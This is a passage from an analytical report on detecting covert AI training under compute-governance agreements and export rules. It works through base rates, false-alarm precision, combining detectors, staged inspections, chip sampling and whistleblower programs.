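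Axelsson also expected people to stop believing a detector if half its alarms were false, but had no computer security experiments to support this. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this on 51 volunteers, many of them students. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86%. The second group took about 40% longer and passed on many more false alarms to a senior analyst. Its median precision was 33%, compared with 80% for the first group. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how many real attacks they recognized, which is some evidence against Axelsson's prediction. The session lasted only an hour, though, and the second group saw just seven real attacks. People who have dealt with false alarms for years may behave differently.

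Over time, false alarms can lead to misses because staff tell the detector to ignore whatever caused them. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Contributors added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and about 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. An attacker without special privileges could meet 64% of the exceptions based on a file's location or name, just by choosing a suitable filename. Similarly, if a monitoring body stopped investigating a type of scientific program after too many false alarms, anyone who learned of the exception could disguise training as that program.

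Researchers can at least make the problem visible by reporting precision along with the detection rate, as Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They warn that precision is also misleading if the test data contain an unrealistically high share of attacks. They surveyed researchers who had written leading papers in the field, and 77% of those who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy is common in security research.

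*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a score that accounts for the base rate. The score is the fraction by which the detector's output reduces the initial uncertainty about whether there is an attack. For the training classifier, it would be about 86% at a base rate of 1 in 2 and 33% at 1 in 10,000. An official who saw the 33% score would not guess that 99.7% of alarms at that base rate were false. Precision is therefore more useful for deciding what to do.

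### Training is common, but forbidden training is rare

The calculations above count any training as a violation, but nearly all the training on most AI clusters is lawful. The share of cases that involve training is therefore a different base rate from the share that involve forbidden training. A classifier that recognizes training can have high precision in detecting training but near-zero precision in detecting violations.

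Suppose a monitoring body watches 1,000 clusters for a month. Developers are lawfully training models on 300, somebody is training covertly on one, and the other 699 are running inference or something else. The table shows the expected alarms, first if the body treats all training as suspicious, and then if it ignores training that the operator has declared.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms from lawful training | False alarms from other work | Precision |
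|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect at recognizing training | 1 | 300 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 98.9% detection, 3.06% false positives | 0.99 | 297 | 21 | 0.3% |
| Perfect, compared with declarations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 98.9% and 3.06%, compared with declarations | 0.99 | 0 | 21 | 4% |

Without declarations, most false alarms come from lawful training that the classifier correctly identifies as training, so even a perfect classifier would barely reduce the total. Comparing the classifier's output with declarations removes those alarms. The remaining 21 come from the classifier's own mistakes, so a lower false positive rate makes a big difference only after this comparison.

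Security teams call alarms like the 300 "benign triggers", meaning that the alert correctly detected what it was designed to find, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues found that 49% of the alerts at the supercomputing center were benign triggers, and at least another 27% were failed attacks. The researchers warn that such cases make it hard to teach a classifier to find successful attacks, since the data usually label activity only as malicious or harmless. A set of recordings labeled "training" and "not training" has a similar limitation, because neither label shows whether the activity was allowed.

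Missing or late declarations would also cause false alarms. If operators fail to declare 2% of their 300 lawful runs on time, six lawful runs would look covert. Even a perfect classifier would then raise seven alarms, only one of them real. Getting operators to declare their runs on time could improve precision more than further work on the classifier.

A violator can also declare a small, lawful training run and use the chips for a forbidden one. The classifier would detect training, but this would raise no alarm because the operator had declared training. To catch this, the monitoring body would have to check the declared details, especially the amount of computation.

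### Searching millions of buildings

The base rate is much lower in a search for hidden facilities, because almost every building is innocent. Consider an invented country with 5 million commercial buildings, 10 of which hide AI clusters. The base rate is 1 in 500,000. Suppose the search finds 8 of the 10, a detection rate of 80%. Nobody has measured the false positive rate of such a search, so the rates here are hypothetical:

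| Hypothetical false positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 14% |

For half the alarms to be real, the search could wrongly flag only 8 of the 5 million buildings, or about 1 in 600,000. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, 20 teams each visiting one building per working day would need about a year to check the alarms.

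Koopmanschap and Barten note that 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, which a site with about 1,000 H100-equivalents might use for cooling. If the invented country is similar, a crude search that flagged every building with chillers would produce about 150,000 false alarms. Even if all 10 hidden sites had chillers, only 1 alarm in 15,000 would be real.

Starting with a shorter list raises the base rate. If the 10 hidden clusters were all among 3,000 large data centers, the base rate would be 1 in 300. With 80% detection and 0.1% false positives, screening would produce 8 real alarms and about 3 false ones, a precision of 73%.

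That calculation is too optimistic, because a false positive rate measured on all buildings will be too low for those that most resemble the target. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows this effect in software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary innocent cases, but 39% of innocent cases that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of all cases were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary innocent cases and 3.9% with only hard ones.

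Similarly, a search that flags few buildings overall might still flag 10% of innocent data centers, because they closely resemble covert training clusters. That would produce about 299 false alarms among the 3,000 data centers, and precision would be under 3%. Narrowing a search helps only if the detector can still tell the remaining cases apart.

### One country already under suspicion

An alarm is much more likely to be correct when there was already good reason for suspicion. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular rival is running a hidden training project. This probability, called the prior, takes the place of the base rate in Bayes' rule. An intelligence service then investigates the whole country, using methods with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate.

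Out of 1,000 situations like this one, 100 would contain a hidden project, and 80 of those would produce an alarm. Of the 900 without a project, 45 would also produce an alarm. So 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64%, would be real. Of the 875 situations with no alarm, 20 would contain a project, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a project from 10% to about 2.3%.

The results for other priors, with the same two error rates, are:

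| Prior | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 87% | 8% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

A false positive rate of 5% would be unworkable for 5 million buildings, since it would flag 250,000 of them. It is tolerable here because the service is asking one question about one country. Even so, a 64% probability is weak support for a public accusation, because more than a third of such alarms would be false.

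### What silence proves

The absence of an alarm also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − d)/(1 − f). In the country example, it is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so finding nothing divides the odds of a project by nearly five. The false negative rate mainly determines how reassuring this is. If the service could detect only 30% of projects, finding nothing would lower the probability from 10% to 7.6%. If it could detect 95%, the probability would fall to 0.6%.

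Detection rates depend on the size of the site. A satellite search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against an unconcealed site with 100,000 chips, but it hardly changes the probability of the 390-chip violation that the draft treaty would have to prevent.

When violations are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, even if the detector is useless. Axelsson found that when there was no alarm, the chance that there had been no break-in stayed close to 100% whatever the detection rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitoring body's claim that its clean results are "99.99% reliable" may therefore reflect only the rarity of violations.

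High confidence that each unflagged building has no cluster also doesn't justify high confidence that none of them do. In the country with 5 million buildings, the chance that an unflagged building hides a cluster is about 1 in 2.5 million. But if the search has an independent 20% chance of missing each of the 10 hidden sites, there is an 89% chance that it misses at least one.

Repeating a search helps only if the new search could catch what the last one missed. Four searches of the suspected country, all finding nothing, would lower the probability of a project from 10% to about 0.02% if their misses were independent. If the project were underground and every search used the same satellites, the probability would stay near the 2.3% reached after the first search. Yang and colleagues found a similar blind spot in four years of security data, where network alerts could not have revealed 4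 of the 11 successful attacks, however many alerts the security team examined.

### Where a prior could come from

Nobody knows how common covert training is or will be. The 10% and 1 in 10,000 figures are both made up, and each way of replacing them with evidence has its own weaknesses.

Past treaties offer one way to estimate how likely a country is to cheat. If 5 out of 100 members of similar agreements had broken them over 20 years, 5% might be a reasonable first guess for any one member over a 20-year period. But the historical count includes only violations that somebody discovered, and countries might have stronger or weaker reasons to cheat on AI than on nuclear or chemical weapons. Analysts can raise or lower the estimate using intelligence about a country's plans, purchases and staff, but they must not count the same satellite image both in the prior and as a new alarm.

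Untraced chips indicate the opportunity for a violation, which is different from its probability. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips, or 22% of the total, to a named company. Most of those chips probably have ordinary owners, so 22% is not the chance of a hidden project.

Inspectors could measure the base rate at known clusters directly by inspecting a random sample, whether or not there had been an alarm. By the rule of 3, about 300 clean inspections would show that the base rate was below 1%, and about 30,000 would show that it was below 1 in 10,000, provided that inspectors always recognize a violation. This can't work for hidden facilities because they aren't on any list.

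It is also possible to work backward from the number of alarms. If a is the share of all cases that raise an alarm, then a = bd + (1 − b)f, which rearranges to:

b = (a − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the training classifier raises an alarm at 4% of clusters whose operators have declared no training. With its measured error rates, the estimated base rate of violations is (0.04 − 0.0306)/(0.989 − 0.0306), or about 1%. But the true false positive rate is uncertain, and as calculated earlier, the test data might be compatible with a rate from about 2% to 5%. If it is 2%, the estimated base rate is about 2%. If it is 4% or more, false alarms alone could account for all the alarms, and there might be no violations. The method works when violations are common, but when they are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can be as large as the base rate being estimated.

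Since any single prior is open to dispute, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers a similar problem in detecting deception, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. This is especially important between rivals. In the table for one country, a government with a prior of 1% would put the probability of a project at 14% after an alarm, while one with a prior of 30% would put it at 87%. They could disagree completely about what to do even if both calculate correctly. A technical body could avoid taking sides by publishing the likelihood ratio, which is 16 here, and letting each government apply its own prior.

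### Why a better detector changes the base rate

All these calculations treat the base rate as fixed, as it would be in a test for a disease. But the base rate of covert training can depend on how good detection is, because a potential violator can choose not to train covertly if the risk of being caught is too high.

In the simplest model, an operator gains G from a violation and incurs a penalty P if caught. With a detection rate of d, the violation is worthwhile if G is greater than dP. If the penalty is four times the gain, violations are worthwhile only when the detection rate is below 25%. False alarms weaken deterrence if the authorities punish every alarm without investigating, because at a false alarm rate of f, an honest operator faces an expected penalty too, equal to fP. Cheating then adds only (d − f)P to the expected penalty, so a detector that flags the innocent and the guilty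 equally often doesn't deter anyone.

Deterrence can make a good detector look bad. Suppose there are 10,000 known clusters, and that replacing a weak detector with a strong one persuades nine out of ten violators to stop:

| | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Violations | 100 | 10 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 0.5 |
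| False alarms | 99 | 100 |
| Precision | 34% | 9% |

The strong detector almost eliminates undetected violations, but its precision is much lower because there are few violations left to find. An official who judged the detectors only by the share of alarms that were real would keep the weak one. So low precision isn't always a sign of failure, although somebody still has to deal with the 100 false alarms.

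The size of the effect for covert training is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't say what response would deter violations. Deterrence also depends on how well potential violators believe the detector works, and they may be wrong. A modest risk of detection might deter a company that could lose its business, while a government that sees a secret model as vital to its security might accept a high risk.

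Some violators who appear to stop may have switched to a method the detector can't see, such as a new disguise or a hidden site. The number of alarms would fall whether those violators had switched or given up, so a monitoring body couldn't tell the difference from its alarm records alone.

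## Combining evidence to reduce both errors

When violations are rare, a single detector produces too many false alarms to support an accusation. A monitoring body can do better by combining several detectors, but how much better depends on how it combines them and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Requiring agreement or accepting any alarm

Suppose two detectors examine the same case. The monitoring body can act only if both raise an alarm, or it can act if either does. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely, the combined rates are:

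| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | d₁ × d₂ | f₁ × f₂ |
| Either is enough | 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |

Raising an alarm only when both detectors flag a case reduces false alarms, because an innocent case must trigger both. It also increases misses, because a violator can escape by evading just one. Raising an alarm when either detector flags a case increases false alarms and reduces misses.

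In the next table, every detector has the 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false positive rate of the training classifier described earlier. The table covers a million cases with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so 100 are violations.

| Rule | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.1 | 30,600 | 0.3% |
| Two, both must agree | 2.2 | 936 | 9% |
| Three, all must agree | 3.3 | 29 | 77% |
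| Two, either is enough | 0.01 | 60,300 | 0.2% |
| Three, at least two must agree | 0.04 | 2,750 | 3.5% |

Requiring three detectors to agree removes more than 99.9% of the false alarms and adds about two misses. This is a very good trade only because these detectors rarely miss anything. Suppose instead that three search methods each find 40% of hidden facilities and wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent buildings. Requiring all three to agree would find only 6% of the facilities, while accepting a flag from any one would find 78% and wrongly flag about 0.3% of innocent buildings.

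The rule in the last row of the table reduces both errors compared with a single detector, but it treats an alarm from two detectors the same as an alarm from all three. The chance of a violation is 77% when all three raise an alarm and about 0.1% when exactly two do. A real violation would set off all three 97% of the time, so a missing third alarm is strong evidence against one. The monitoring body should therefore record which detectors raised an alarm, as well as how many.

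### Mistakes with a common cause

The 77% figure holds only if the errors are independent, and often they won't be. A weather simulation with a regular cycle of heavy computation might look like training in its power draw, temperature and network traffic. Power and temperature are especially closely linked.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a certain share of each detector's false alarms comes from innocent work that fools all the detectors, and that the rest of their errors are independent. With the same error rates and base rate as before, precision would be:

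| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 77% |
| 1% | 7% | 22% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Even a 1% overlap in false positives lowers the combined precision of three detectors from 77% to 22%. At 10% overlap, adding detectors could not bring the combined false positive rate below about 0.3%, because all of them would still flag the same misleading jobs.

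Detectors can also miss the same violations, which mainly weakens the rule that accepts any alarm. Two detectors that each catch 60% of violations would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they missed exactly the same ones. There is some reason to expect overlap on known chips, because the detectors from Rahman and Tajdari and from Gargiulo and Kulp used different readings but both had trouble with training disguised as inference.

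Researchers could measure how often two detectors raise the same false alarms by running both on the same innocent jobs. If each had a false positive rate of 3.06% and their errors were independent, both would flag about 9 of the same jobs in 10,000. If they both flagged the same 155, about half of each detector's false alarms would have a common cause. The two teams tested their detectors on different machines and different jobs, so their published error rates can't show how often both would be wrong about the same job.

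Repeated readings from one job raise the same problem. The training classifier's likelihood ratio is about 32, so treating 20 flagged windows as independent would give a combined ratio of 32^20, or about 10^30, which is near-certainty. But if the job is innocent work that resembles training, all 20 alarms come from the same mistake.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent readings a set of related ones is worth:

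effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of windows and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 2,880 windows from one chip in a day are equivalent to about 10 independent readings, and so are the windows from a whole month. Errors in windows far apart in time may be less correlated than this assumes, but a different kind of evidence would usually help more than another month of the same kind.

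### Checking in stages

Running several detectors on every case would be expensive, so a monitoring body would probably start with a cheap check and examine only the flagged cases more closely. Scher and Thiergart outline such a process. Inspectors first exclude computers that have too few chips, or the wrong type, for a large training run. Operators of the remaining computers keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors then check the register until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

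In the following invented example, a monitoring body examines a million jobs. Of these, 100 are covert training, 300,000 are lawful training and the rest are other work. The screening stage uses the training classifier's measured rates, and the rates for later stages are assumptions. Each later stage examines only the cases still under suspicion after the previous one.

| Stage | Covert runs still under suspicion | Innocent jobs still under suspicion | Precision |
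|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Screening for training | 99 | 318,000 | 0.03% |
| Comparison with declarations | 89 | 27,400 | 0.3% |
| Request for an explanation | 80 | 2,700 | 3% |
| Partial rerunning | 76 | 137 | 36% |
| Inspection | 72 | 1.4 | 98% |

By the end, nearly every remaining alarm is real, but the body has missed 28 violations instead of one. A violation that an early stage clears never reaches the later ones, however good they are. The early stages should therefore clear a case only with good reason, even if that leaves many false alarms for the later stages to remove.

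**Screening** removes most of the work that isn't training but leaves lawful training under suspicion.

**Comparison with declarations** rules out most lawful training. In the example, operators declared 98% of lawful training on time. But 10% of violators declared their runs as something permitted, so this stage clears them.

The body can catch some false declarations by checking whether the declared work would have kept the chips busy the whole time they were running. This is difficult because efficiency varies widely, with Baker and colleagues citing utilization rates from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's theoretical speed. Suppose inspectors assume 50%, but an honest operator manages only 40%. The declared work will then account for only 80% of the chip-hours, and the operator will seem to be hiding the other 20%. If inspectors assume 40% and a violator achieves 50%, the violator can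 finish the declared work early and have 20% of the chip-hours left over. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, that is equivalent to 2,000 chips, about five times the 390 needed for the treaty violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors base their assumption on what is achievable in practice and help inefficient operators reach it.

**Requesting an explanation** takes little effort and can clear up cases of late paperwork or unusual but lawful work. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions of arms control treaties, where experts from each side discuss ambiguous findings. A violator who lies convincingly would be missed, and any violator would learn from the request that somebody is suspicious. In the example, this stage clears 90% of the innocent jobs and 10% of the violations.

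**Partial rerunning** tests whether the operator's account is true. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Inspectors pick one, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they get the next checkpoint. For inference, they can rerun a random selection of prompts. Both kinds of rerun must use computers that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the code could be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

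Rerunning a program can cause a false alarm because it doesn't always give exactly the same result. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. Baker and colleagues think inspectors can control this variation or allow for it statistically, and report that in some experiments it was small compared with the signs of cheating.

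An operator might also escape detection by joining records from different training runs and presenting them as a single run. The records would be inconsistent only at the joins. If 2 segments out of 1,000 were inconsistent, rerunning 50 random segments would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment. Making the operator use the training data in a verifiably random order defends against several other kinds of forgery, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains.

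Inspection can remove most of the remaining false alarms, because inspectors can look at the machines, read the records and question the staff. They miss violations when the evidence is gone before they arrive. An inspection also costs far more than any earlier stage, so only a few cases should reach it.

All of this assumes errors at different stages are independent. If the same false records would satisfy both the official who asks for an explanation and the inspector who visits later, the inspection adds much less than the table suggests.

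### Random checks on chips

The body can send a random sample of cleared cases to the later stages to catch some of the violations it missed. A violator with a false declaration would then still face some risk of being caught.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed random checks of individual chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about its training runs to show which run had produced each snapshot. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and a snapshot that matched no declared run would raise an alarm. Because the snapshots would remain after a run ended, inspectors wouldn't have to arrive during the run.

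If f is the share of chips taking part in a violation (not the false positive rate, as elsewhere) and inspectors check n chips, the chance that they pick at least one of those chips is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

When inspectors check only a small share of the chips, this gives almost the same answer as the IAEA's formula for containers. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 390 for covert training. Then f is 0.00039, and inspectors must check about 5,900 chips for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 390. If only half of those 390 had kept a usable snapshot, inspectors would have to check twice as many chips.

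In random checking, an alarm from any chip counts, so more checks raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of detection. If each check had a 0.1% chance of wrongly finding an unexplained snapshot, 5,900 independent checks would produce about six false alarms, and an honest country would almost certainly face at least one. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 1%, each check could give a false alarm only about once in 590,000 times. Inspectors would need to rerun the work to resolve a mismatch before treating it as a violation.

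Sampling can also help to find hidden facilities. Shavit's plan includes tracking the chip supply, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout their working lives. If a company had moved 1% of its chips to a hidden site, inspectors who asked to see 230 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the moved chips. Ownership records alone would not reveal the move. Chips that an honest company had lost or thrown away would cause false alarms unless the company had kept good records.

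### Adding up a run split into pieces

Each stage so far examines one job at a time, so a training run split across several jobs could pass all of them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider three forms of this problem. A developer might train a model in consecutive pieces through different accounts or cloud providers, train it in several places at once, or make the work look like something other than training.

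Seferis and Fist propose a two-step method. First, a provider compares each job with thresholds for total computation, computation per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. The provider classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total computation well below the legal limit, at 10^24 operations for a limit of 10^26, so that pieces of a larger run are still included in the calculation.

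The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest training runs.
2. Providers can record how much computing each job uses and how much data it moves, without reading the customer's code.
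3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more to train would be out of date.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that sharing this information across countries is mainly a political problem. The method also needs identity checks that can link different accounts to their real owner, since without them it might never combine the information from those accounts.

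The case for a high detection rate is that a disguise can add activity but can't remove the computation and communication that training needs. Seferis and Fist identify one exception, which is training in separate places with almost no exchange of data. Small experiments, using four groups of eight H100s and models of up to a billion parameters, have cut communication by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist argue that a very large run would still exchange a detectable amount of data after a thousandfold cut, and that nobody knows whether the technique works at that scale. If it did, they say, measurements built into the hardware might become necessary.

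Seferis and Fist argue for their method but report no measured error rates. Its false positive rate could be high, since exceeding any one threshold is enough for initial suspicion, and large inference services and scientific simulations would often exceed one. The method also adds up the operations of consecutive jobs without checking that they belong to the same model, so a company that lawfully trained 100 separate models with 10^24 operations each would reach the 10^26 limit. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because so few companies can afford the largest runs.

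That reasoning is plausible for a limit of 10^26 operations but much weaker for the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. About 3,100 H100s at 34% utilization would take three years to perform 10^26 operations, so a speed threshold at that level would affect only large customers. About 31 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in the same time. Far more than ten providers could host a run that small, and many ordinary customers would exceed the threshold.

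### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Another way to find unexplained work is to look for its results. A model trained in secret is of little use outside a data center unless somebody can get the model or its outputs out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford proposal, describes a device that would record all traffic between an AI cluster and the outside world.

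The device calculates a hash of the data passing through it, which is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but would almost certainly be different if the data changed. Inspectors keep the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later demand the data behind some of the hashes. A separate secure facility then checks that the data match the hashes and reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same output.

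Recording all traffic matters because someone can send a model out of a data center quickly. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 20 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is typical at the edge of a data center, could carry that in 1.6 seconds, so occasional checks would probably miss it.

The inspectors and the operator don't have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the operator can check that only hashes leave. The device also removes ways of hiding messages in the timing of the traffic or in the technical labels on each packet. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it needs, so neither can use them to pass on information.

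Cankaya and colleagues assume somebody physically monitors the building so no traffic can bypass the device, and the operator stores all the recorded data for as long as the agreement requires. They designed the device for sites with 100,000 chips or more that mainly answer outside customers' text requests. They expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months.

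The recordings would make a false declaration harder to maintain, because the operator would need an innocent explanation for all the data that left. But the device doesn't directly detect covert training, and an operator could still train a model and use it inside the same building. Cankaya and colleagues say that also recording traffic between the chips could help with this. The proposal leaves finding hidden facilities to other methods. False alarms could occur if the operator lost some stored data or a rerun gave a slightly different answer. How often either would happen depends on the rerunning stage, which the proposal doesn't try to solve.

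A check for parameter files would probably make errors for different reasons than a power sensor would. A training run that imitates the power draw of inference still produces a file of parameters, while a weather simulation that looks like training on a power meter doesn't. Combining the two methods is therefore more useful than combining two power sensors.

### Which of the six layers fail together

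Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each a set of methods that could in principle check compliance by itself. Three are technical and three depend on people. They call the layers largely independent, but some have important weaknesses in common:

| Layer | What could make it miss a violation | Layers with a similar weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A flaw or a deliberate backdoor in the chip | Few, if the other devices come from separate suppliers |
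| Devices that record data passing between chips | Tampering, encryption, or connections they don't cover | Sensors, if the same seals and cameras protect both |
| Sensors that measure power and other physical signals | Tampering, or a violation smaller than the measurement error | Data recorders, if the same seals and cameras protect both |
| Whistleblower programs | A small, loyal and closely watched staff | Interviews and human intelligence |
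| Interviews with staff | People who know little or lie well | Whistleblower programs and human intelligence |
| National intelligence | Strict secrecy and good counterintelligence | Whistleblower programs and interviews, when it relies on human sources |

The chip's security features are the layer most vulnerable to a single flaw. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and one discovery could affect every chip of the same design. The two layers that use external devices avoid this problem, but both need equipment inside the operator's building and a trusted place to analyze the results. An operator who could open sealed equipment without leaving a trace might defeat both.

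People can report things that no sensor would pick up. A whistleblower program encourages employees to tell inspectors about violations and protects those who do. An operator might watch its employees' computers and phones, so Baker and colleagues suggest that it send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had talked. Inspectors could also show employees what the operator had declared about their work and ask whether it was true. An employee who didn't know of a violation might still notice that the declaration was wrong.

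The chance that someone reports a covert project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of N people independently has a probability p of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^N. OpenAI listed 287 of its own staff as contributors to GPT-4. If p were 1%, a project of that size would have a 94% chance of being reported, and a project with 20 people would have an 18% chance.

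Real employees don't decide independently. An operator can choose loyal people, divide the work so that few of them understand it, and punish the first person who speaks out. These measures would weaken whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence at the same time. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the staff a project needs, although some people would probably still build the data centers and run the organization.

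Whistleblowers can cause false alarms too. An employee may misunderstand a lawful project, hold a grudge or want a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when independent evidence confirms the report. This in effect requires two sources to agree, which reduces the incentive to make things up, but an honest person whose report nobody can confirm gets no reward.

The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services instead of finding them itself. Intercepted messages and hacked computers can reveal a violation even when no employee is willing to report it. But reports from two governments are not independent evidence if both rely on the same informant.

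The technical and human layers are the two most likely to fail for different reasons. They also strengthen each other, because tampering with sensors or chips takes specialists, any of whom might reveal it. A determined government could still weaken both layers by pressuring its citizens and interfering with the equipment.

If each of the six layers caught half of all violations, and the monitoring body investigated an alarm from any of them, six independent layers would together catch 98%. If the three technical layers always failed together, and the three human layers also failed together but independently of the technical ones, the six would catch only 75%. If each layer had a false positive rate of 1%, six independent layers would wrongly flag about 6% of innocent cases, so an alarm from one layer should lead to further checks before anyone makes an accusation. The 50% detection rate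 is invented, and Baker and colleagues say many of the technical methods still have to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them. The human layers could start sooner, but their detection rates are just as uncertain.

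## What false alarms and misses cost

An error rate measures how often mistakes happen, but not how much harm they do or who suffers it. If a cloud company wrongly suspends a customer's job, the customer bears most of the loss. A war could result if a government wrongly concludes that a rival is secretly building a dangerous model.

### Cloud providers and their customers

A provider that receives an alarm can suspend the job or let it continue while staff ask questions. Suspension does little harm to a chatbot with a working copy on another cloud, but a training run is much harder to move. The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* (2026) gives the example of a run that stops on day six when the latest usable copy of the model is from day four, so the team has to repeat two days of work. On 10,000 chips, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating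 that work would cost $960,000. The team might also have to transfer its training data and find another provider with enough free chips.

Letting the job continue avoids that loss, but the investigation may expose trade secrets, because the best evidence of what a customer is doing is often its code, data and training records. Some of the largest cloud companies also build AI models, so the investigator may be a competitor. A cleared customer gets its chips back, but the provider's staff will still know what they read. This is a good reason to leave such checks until late. In the staged example from the last section, only about 2,700 of 999,900 innocent jobs reached the stage where inspectors rerun the customer's code.

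If the law holds a provider responsible for misses, its own losses come mainly from them. Suppose turning away a customer costs the provider $1 million and missing a violation costs it $100 million. The provider would save money by turning away a group of customers even if 98% of them were innocent. The innocent customers' losses don't affect that decision unless they can sue or the law protects them.

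### The American rule on remote access

Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has put many companies in roughly this position. Chinese companies can't lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but many had been renting time on them in Southeast Asia. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center will use the chips to provide these customers with large amounts of computing power. A data center that starts serving them later also needs one, even if its operator had no part in the original sale.

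The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed summed over all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for the draft treaty, that many chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days. An analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, quoted in Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, put the threshold at about one megawatt and expected it to cover most data centers.

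The rule counts the computing power that a customer can use, whatever the customer runs, with an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. Nobody has to distinguish training from inference, but providers must find out who their customers really are. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, checks should cover indirect as well as direct ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that access through an intermediary counts too. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers training models for a restricted company. A provider can therefore know exactly who its customer is and still miss a violation if it doesn't know whom the customer is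 working for.

Legally, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day notes. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. This should catch more violators, since they can't escape by refusing to answer. It will also cause false alarms about honest data centers that keep poor records, though nobody has published an estimate of how many.

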